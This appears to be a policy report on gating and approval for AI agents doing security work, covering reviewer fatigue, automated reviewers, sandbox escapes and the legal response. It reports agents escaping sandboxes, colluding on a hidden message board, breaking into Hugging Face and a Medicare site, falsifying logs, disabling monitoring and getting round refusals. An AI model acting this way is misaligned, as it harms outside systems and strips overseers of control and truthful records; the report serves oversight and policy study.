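Experienced users also require advance approval less often. According to Anthropic data reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users interrupt the agent more often, at about 9 percent of steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping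 in at that point works for code the user can restore, but it can't undo an exploit that has already opened a patient's record.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, however, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. The researchers favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

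*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, provides the clearest evidence linking approval habits to harm. User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80, actions ran under automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

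These records also matter for software that learns from a user's past answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. If the hospital's tester approves thirty password guesses in a row, the software shouldn't assume that the tester wants it to stop asking about passwords.

### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

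Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. For example, the hospital's tester might approve a harmful exploit because the agent called it safe, or overlook a wrong address because the agent gave no warning about it.

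Alarm fatigue sets in when most warnings are false and people stop paying attention to them. Approval requests can cause it because they are warnings, usually about something harmless. A second problem is that each request comes from the agent proposing the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both describe approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

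### Experiments with human reviewers

Anthropic ran the largest experiment on approval requests. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

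The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which probably lowered their catch rate throughout. The low stakes don't explain the decline, because they stayed the same during a session. Anthropic used the experiment to justify a change to its product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

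People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. They had only 18 requests to read, all in plain language, and a much larger share were unwarranted than in ordinary use. Some of their approvals are also hard to call mistakes. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome.

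People who check can still miss flaws. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A tester could similarly confirm that an exploit works on the private copy of the portal without checking whether it also changes patient records.

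Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on web pages with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, mainly because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

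### How far findings from other fields carry over

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned pilots. Like a tester approving requests, a pilot watches a system that is nearly always right, so a rare failure is easy to miss. But pilots practise handling rare failures in simulators, while a tester may never have seen a dangerous request. Mixing in a few fake dangerous requests that would do no harm if approved would give testers similar practice.

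Medical research supports the finding that wrong advice leads people into errors, but gives less reason to think that extra time is enough to prevent those errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, notes that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse.

Reviewing approval requests resembles security monitoring, where most alerts are false. But a security analyst can leave an alert unread while everyone else keeps working. An agent waits for an answer, so a tired reviewer is more likely to approve the request than to ignore it. Refusing may also create more work for the reviewer, who has to find another way to finish the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

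Expertise seems to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, a good deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. The bias was much weaker, or absent, where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Five of the nine studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the general public.

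A professional penetration tester working for a real client would therefore probably catch more than 13.6 percent of dangerous requests. None of these experiments had penetration testers approve exploits, so they don't show how many more.

### Catching five dangerous requests out of 200

Even a fairly good reviewer is likely to miss something over a long test. Suppose the agent testing the hospital's portal makes 200 requests and the tester should refuse five of them. If the tester has a 70 percent chance of catching each of the five, the chance of catching them all is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. In the other 83 percent of tests, at least one dangerous action goes ahead.

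Fewer and clearer requests could improve these odds. The catch rates in the middle three rows below are assumptions:

| Situation | Chance of catching each | Chance of catching all five | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| Fewer requests | 80% | 33% | 1 |
| Clearer requests | 85% | 44% | 0.75 |
| Fewer and clearer requests | 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| A reviewer who catches as few as Anthropic's testers did | 13.6% | Less than 0.01% | 4.3 |

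The calculation assumes that the five decisions are independent. If the tester's misses tend to cluster, for example on an afternoon when the tester is tired, the chance of catching all five is higher than 17 percent, but the average number missed stays the same.

To reduce the number of requests, the software could allow 160 harmless actions under fixed rules and leave 40 for the tester. Reviewing all 200 at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes, so the tester could spend two and a half minutes on each of the 40 in the same time. But if the rules wrongly allow a dangerous action, the tester gets no chance to stop it. The software can also refuse some dangerous actions outright, such as those aimed at an address outside the scope. If it refused three of the five, the tester would have a 49 percent chance of catching both of the others, even if the chance of catching each one stayed at 70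 percent.

Clearer approval requests seem to help people reject harmful actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions. Volunteers who saw a conventional short request approved 55.0 percent of the harmful actions. Those who also saw the exact command, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5 percent. A third version organized the same facts around a statement of what the action would do, given the earlier steps, and lowered the figure to 24.2 percent. Most of the improvement came from the added information. The further improvement from better organization could be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more.

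With the catch rates from this experiment, the chance of stopping all five dangerous requests rises from about 2 percent with the conventional version to 25 percent with the clearest one. The clearest version took a median of 33 seconds to read, compared with 16 for the conventional one. Volunteers using it also refused 14.2 percent of harmless actions, compared with 8.3 percent. Among the 195 harmless requests in the example, that would mean about 28 mistaken refusals instead of 16.

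The evidence that fewer requests make people more careful is weaker. Yan had one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. Participants chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions when the software asked.

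### Why developers use automated reviewers

Frequent approval requests can make an agent less safe if they lead its user to switch approval off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for Auto-review, the model that checks Codex's requests to act outside its restricted area, or sandbox.

The researchers illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, for which Auto-review cut the user's interruptions from 720 to three. Codex carried out 9,280 of the actions inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

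Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August. By November 12 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

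Auto mode allows read-only actions and edits to project files without review. A fast filter checks everything else, and a slower check examines whatever the filter flags. The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

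### How often automated reviewers are wrong

Automated reviewers' error rates depend heavily on the test:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early auto mode | Real use by Anthropic's staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Early auto mode | Artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not tested |
| Auto mode in August | Commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not given |
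| Early auto mode | Deliberately ambiguous requests | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Artificial cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% | 0.9% of actions that users had approved in real use |

The 17 percent figure comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

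*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests written to leave the exact target or the limits of the task unclear, such as cancelling "my stale job". More than a third of the agent's changes were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. The reviewer missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous actions that did reach it. The researchers stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they chose much harder cases. A penetration test with an unclear scope can contain many such cases.

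Auto mode's reviewer has since improved. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a safety company, test the reviewer with artificial attacks, and then gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting. The share of Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. The final round included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to known cases.

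Automated review also helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a file or web page to take over the agent. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, such attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, but 5.83 percent of the time with Auto-review. None of the 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode succeeded, but auto mode explains little of that result, because attacks on Claude succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time without it.

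Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

### What agents do after a refusal

A refusal achieves little if the agent then finds another way to do the same thing. OpenAI tested for this with runs that began just after Auto-review had refused a request during ordinary office work. In these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally tried to get around the refusal, but GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI built the test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra couldn't have learned the right answers from it.

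Astra was less obedient when the obstacle came from its environment, such as an access-denied error. It looked for a way around in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards. In a penetration test, the agent may be assigned to get past a denied login, but never a reviewer. The software should therefore label a reviewer's refusal clearly so that the agent can't mistake it for a technical obstacle.

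### Speed and consistency against shared errors

An automated reviewer answers quickly and isn't affected by fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer's block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. But if it fails to recognize one kind of dangerous command, it may let commands of that kind through for every customer.

The agent and its reviewer may also make the same mistakes. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a Codex agent with a narrower job. If both models lack the information that an ordinary scan can crash a certain infusion pump, the agent will propose the scan and the reviewer will approve it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) also found that models rate their own actions as safer than identical content not presented as theirs, especially when they produce and rate an action in the same turn. A separate reviewer that never receives the agent's explanations should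 reduce this bias, but it won't supply information that both models lack.

A person doesn't necessarily catch what the automated reviewer misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked (137 of 937), but only 5 percent of those it missed (six of 116), so the commands it missed were harder for the testers too. In the 200-request example, a second reviewer with the same 70 percent catch rate would raise the chance of stopping all five dangerous requests from 17 to 62 percent if the two made independent mistakes, but wouldn't raise it at all if they always missed the same requests.

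A second opinion can be more useful when it draws on different evidence. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run the code. A reviewer for the hospital could run the exploit on the private copy of the portal and see what changed. Developers can also monitor an agent's reasoning, but this is becoming harder with recent models, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports for Astra.

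Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and that a model hiding its intentions could submit a harmless-looking request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. In the earlier hypothetical test with 2,000 commands, the hospital could let an automated reviewer judge the scans and the trials on the private copy, and have the tester judge the 40 risky commands.

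## When the developer's own agents attack outside systems

Access tiers and identity checks keep dangerous abilities away from people the developer doesn't trust, so they do nothing when the user is the developer itself. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests how well it can hack, and turns off the classifiers that would block hacking so that the test shows the model's full ability. The employee who starts the test has a real identity, a legitimate purpose and permission to use the model. If the agent then attacks a system outside the test, there are fewer safeguards to stop it than if a customer were running it.

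The developer then has to rely on isolation, monitoring and its own staff. Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computer that can reach other systems only by routes the developer allows. Monitoring alerts staff when an agent tries to get out, and staff decide whether to stop the test. If an agent escaped and reached the hospital's patient portal, the hospital would not have signed an agreement on what could be tested and would have no contact to call. Hugging Face was in that position in July 2026.

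### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software through a shared internal service that did. They found previously unknown flaws in this service and escaped through it. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in these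 messages.

Between July 11 and 13, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

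METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face had thought they wanted the answers, but they already had a way to produce the flags. They expected the scoring software to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the attack didn't raise the agents' scores.

Many agents recognized that Hugging Face was outside their task. One held back for this reason until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorization. An approval step does not work if the agent accepts approval from anyone. Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90 percent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined.

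METR took no payment from OpenAI, apart from free use of its models, and could read the agents' full reasoning. But it relied heavily on AI to analyze more than a thousand very long records, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in nine days after it began. Its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

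| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw examples of both |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the shared software service | An alert went off; staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test needn't stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff removed the agents' access, rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests |
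| July 8–13 | Escaped again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut it off |
| July 16–17 | Continued attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19–21 | Gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, make the connection on July 20 and announce it the next day |

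KQED notes that Hugging Face shut the intrusion down on its own, days before OpenAI made the connection.

OpenAI deliberately ran these tests without several gates. It had switched off its classifiers to measure the models' full ability, and it didn't use Auto-review, the model that checks risky actions in Codex. It already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they didn't run on these tests. The agents were isolated in sandboxes, but the isolation failed because every sandbox depended on the same service.

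The June 27 decision is harder to excuse than the sandbox's unknown flaws. Staff had an alert, and they knew that agents were using the service to send messages and move around the network. They had two weeks to prevent the break-in. The leaders who handled the July outage weren't aware of the message board or its significance, so they repaired the service without dealing with the agents' behavior. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

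The agents also tampered with the evidence a monitor would use. METR found at least 96 records in which an agent had falsified the log of its actions, for example by showing one command while running another. These were small trials meant to fool the scoring software. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its monitors. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but METR's finding is a good reason to keep logs where an agent can't reach them.

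### The Medicare breach and cases at other companies

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website during an internal test that wasn't about hacking. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines. The website publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. When the site blocked some of the agent's requests, the agent found a way around the blocks.

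OpenAI's agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the Australian government says the affected site holds only aggregate figures. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned that the agent might have affected three other government health websites (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

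OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the June 18 breach. It didn't discover the breach until August 11, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity. It then waited another 30 days before emailing a public mailbox for reporting software flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A short warning on August 11 would have let the agency start its own search while OpenAI checked the details. The agency hadn't noticed the intrusion either, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why.

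This case shows that strictly isolating agents during hacking tests isn't enough. An agent researching public spending needs the internet, so the developer has to monitor it as it works and stop it when it tries to get past a block.

Other developers have had similar failures. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* says that a configuration mistake had left the sandboxes connected to the internet. Claude got in through weak passwords and unprotected entry points, without needing any previously unknown flaws. Jose and Thomas report that Google and Meta have disclosed incidents too.

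### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. It also paused some training of its upcoming models, including parts of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its research systems. It held back its largest training run until August 28. Some smaller experiments were still on hold when it announced the restart on September 1.

OpenAI now requires agents doing high-risk work to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services they share. These measures are meant to stop an agent that finds one unknown flaw from reaching the internet. Because later changes to the system can open new gaps, OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack the sandboxes regularly.

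OpenAI now monitors every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in Astra's class, it also monitors all other internal use with tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

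This reverses the burden of proof from June, when staff let a suspicious test continue. The timing also looks workable, because the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from their first commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. A pause within an hour would have prevented much of that if the monitor had recognized the activity.

OpenAI says it also added a requirement that a model in Astra's class go through an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends, before employees can use it. This would keep a model with an obvious habit of breaking rules away from internal work. But the evaluation comes too late to prevent misbehavior during training, when the first message board appeared, so OpenAI also plans to test unfinished versions.

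Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage and avoid detection. That shows what Astra can do when instructed. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules, but monitors are meant to catch the cases where a model does break them.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had interfered with its monitoring. The agents were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

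Whatever the agents' reasons, the gate was weak because they could change it. An employee who asks an agent to fix a slow or noisy system may not realize that the monitor is part of that system, and the agent could take the request as permission to change the monitor. If changing the monitor required permissions that no agent held, an agent acting on an ambiguous request couldn't switch it off.

An agent that has weakened a monitor might also deny having done so when staff ask what happened. Staff who investigate an alert therefore need records that the agent didn't write.

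### Whether production safeguards would have prevented the break-in

On September 1, OpenAI said it believed that the safeguards its customers had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It based this on retrospective tests, in which it applied safeguards to recorded activity or ran similar tasks again:

| Safeguard | Result | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for hacking requests | Would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe | They would have blocked the test itself |
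| Customers' instructions and agent software | Attempts to compromise outside systems can fall to less than 1 percent of their former rate | OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary |
| Auto-review | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested | What the agents would have done after a refusal |
| Monitoring of reasoning, as of August | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in | OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident |

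The classifier result supports OpenAI's claim for customers, because a customer who asked for the same hacking work would probably have been refused before the agents started. The classifier doesn't help OpenAI run its own tests safely, because a test of hacking ability can't use a safeguard that blocks hacking.

Replaying a record shows whether a safeguard would have caught an action, but not what would have happened next. When these agents met obstacles, they looked for other routes and shared what they found. A refusal might have stopped them, or they might have tried again with an action that Auto-review missed.

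The hundredfold reduction is impressive, but the number of attempted attacks also depends on how many agents are running. Suppose the safeguards cut the share of agents that would attack outside systems from 50 percent to 0.5 percent. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Among 10,000 of them, 50 would still try. Auto-review and the monitors would have to stop those 50 before they involved other agents, and a single agent's message was enough to start the main message board.

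OpenAI probably ran the new behavioral experiments on other models, since it told METR that even its own researchers couldn't use the research model that drove the attack. The alert is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had tuned the monitor to recognize this kind of incident and because staff can let agents continue after a warning, as they did in June. The new rule on pausing work addresses the second problem.

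No outsider has confirmed the claim in a published investigation. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing whether the safeguards and the company's planned changes were effective.

OpenAI's later decoy test, built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, instead measures how a model behaves when nothing blocks it. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it wasn't avoiding the decoys just by giving up.

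The 56 percent figure shows that, without its safeguards, a model OpenAI sells would often behave much as the unreleased research model did in July. The zero suggests that OpenAI's training fixed much of the problem in Astra, but it doesn't show whether the older safeguards would have worked in July.

If the model makes no attempt in 100 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent, or 0.3 percent after 1,000 runs. OpenAI also designed the decoy test around a failure it already knew about. Astra did attack outside projects in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, which used different temptations. OpenAI's description of the decoy test doesn't mention other agents urging the model on, which was a large part of what happened in July.

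### The legal response

US state officials acted first. On August 4, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena and accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these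 incidents are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks.

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The state could count violations differently, but the court orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

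OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta support his point that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but they don't address the allegation that OpenAI missed its own warnings or described its testing as safer than it was. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.

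The case may also affect how much developers disclose. Much of the public evidence against OpenAI comes from OpenAI itself, and a company that expects a lawsuit may search its records less thoroughly. METR said that concern about a similar effect influenced some of the wording and redactions in its report. But if the complaint's figures are right, voluntary disclosure had left out most of the incidents.

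Australia set up a task force to examine, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime. The country's hacking laws already prohibit unauthorized access to computers. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should consider enforcing such laws before writing new ones for AI.

In the European Union, the dispute is about whether the law covers internal tests. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. It plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent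 of its yearly sales.

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing under real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that it doesn't cover these incidents, because the agents were taking internal tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agrees that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they start to apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could also count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

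The lawyers' reading gives developers a clear rule, but it leaves the outside victim of an escaped agent without the Act's protection. It also fits the research model better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same attack and which OpenAI offers to customers.

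## What gating changes for attackers and defenders

A gate prevents an attack only if the refused attacker has no other good way to carry it out. Suppose a criminal wants to break into the hospital's patient portal, and OpenAI rejects their application for Daybreak Red. If the portal has a published flaw that any scanner can find, the criminal can download an open-weight model instead, and the refusal delays them by perhaps an afternoon. If the break-in needs a zero-day that only the newest gated models can find, the refusal may stop the attack until an open-weight model can find it too. How much gating helps therefore depends on how far open-weight models are behind gated ones, and on how much defenders fix in the meantime.

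### Gated and open-weight models on the same tests

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. They used ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws on which GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 didn't produce a full exploit, one that lets the attacker run any code on the target, for any of the flaws. The best closed models produced one for 20 of them on average.

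Kimi K3 came closer on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven. So a free model could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once it had a way in. At a success rate of one in ten, ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The Last Ones doesn't raise alarms, but a real network might do so after the first few failures.

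The zero on ExploitBench was out of date within weeks. In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, it produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance. Less than six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, anyone could download a model that did about as well on this test.

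Z.ai's own results, which eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports, compare GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Full exploits for 41 browser flaws (UK AISI and CAISI) | Kimi K3: 0 | Best closed models: 20 on average |
| Full exploits in 410 attempts on the same set (Anthropic) | GLM-5.3: 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
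| Score on the same set, with credit for partial progress (Z.ai) | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Finding known flaws, on a test called CyberGym (Z.ai) | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Average progress in the 32-step attack on The Last Ones (UK AISI and CAISI) | Kimi K3: step 17 | Best closed models: step 28.5 |

The results in the first two rows, 20 of 41 and 56 of 410, aren't comparable because they come from different closed models and success may have been counted differently.

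GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at building exploits. Gating flaw-finding therefore does little to hold back an attacker who can run GLM-5.3, but gating exploit development still denies that attacker better exploit-building ability than GLM-5.3 provides.

GLM-5.3's results may overstate what it can do with unfamiliar software. The security lab Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and found that memorized code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has also seen closed models use memorized code, so it isn't clear how much the comparison would change.

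The tests also understate how useful an open-weight model is to an attacker, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards. An attacker without an access tier would face those safeguards, and Astra rarely completes an exploit with them on. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios Irregular gave it and completed three at least once. Although GLM-5.3 is the weaker model, it may already be more useful than Astra to a criminal without an access tier.

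### How many months the lead lasts

Researchers usually measure closed models' lead by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated networks. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI summarizes a similar comparison for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight models*.

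| Who made the estimate | Open-weight models | Lead of closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

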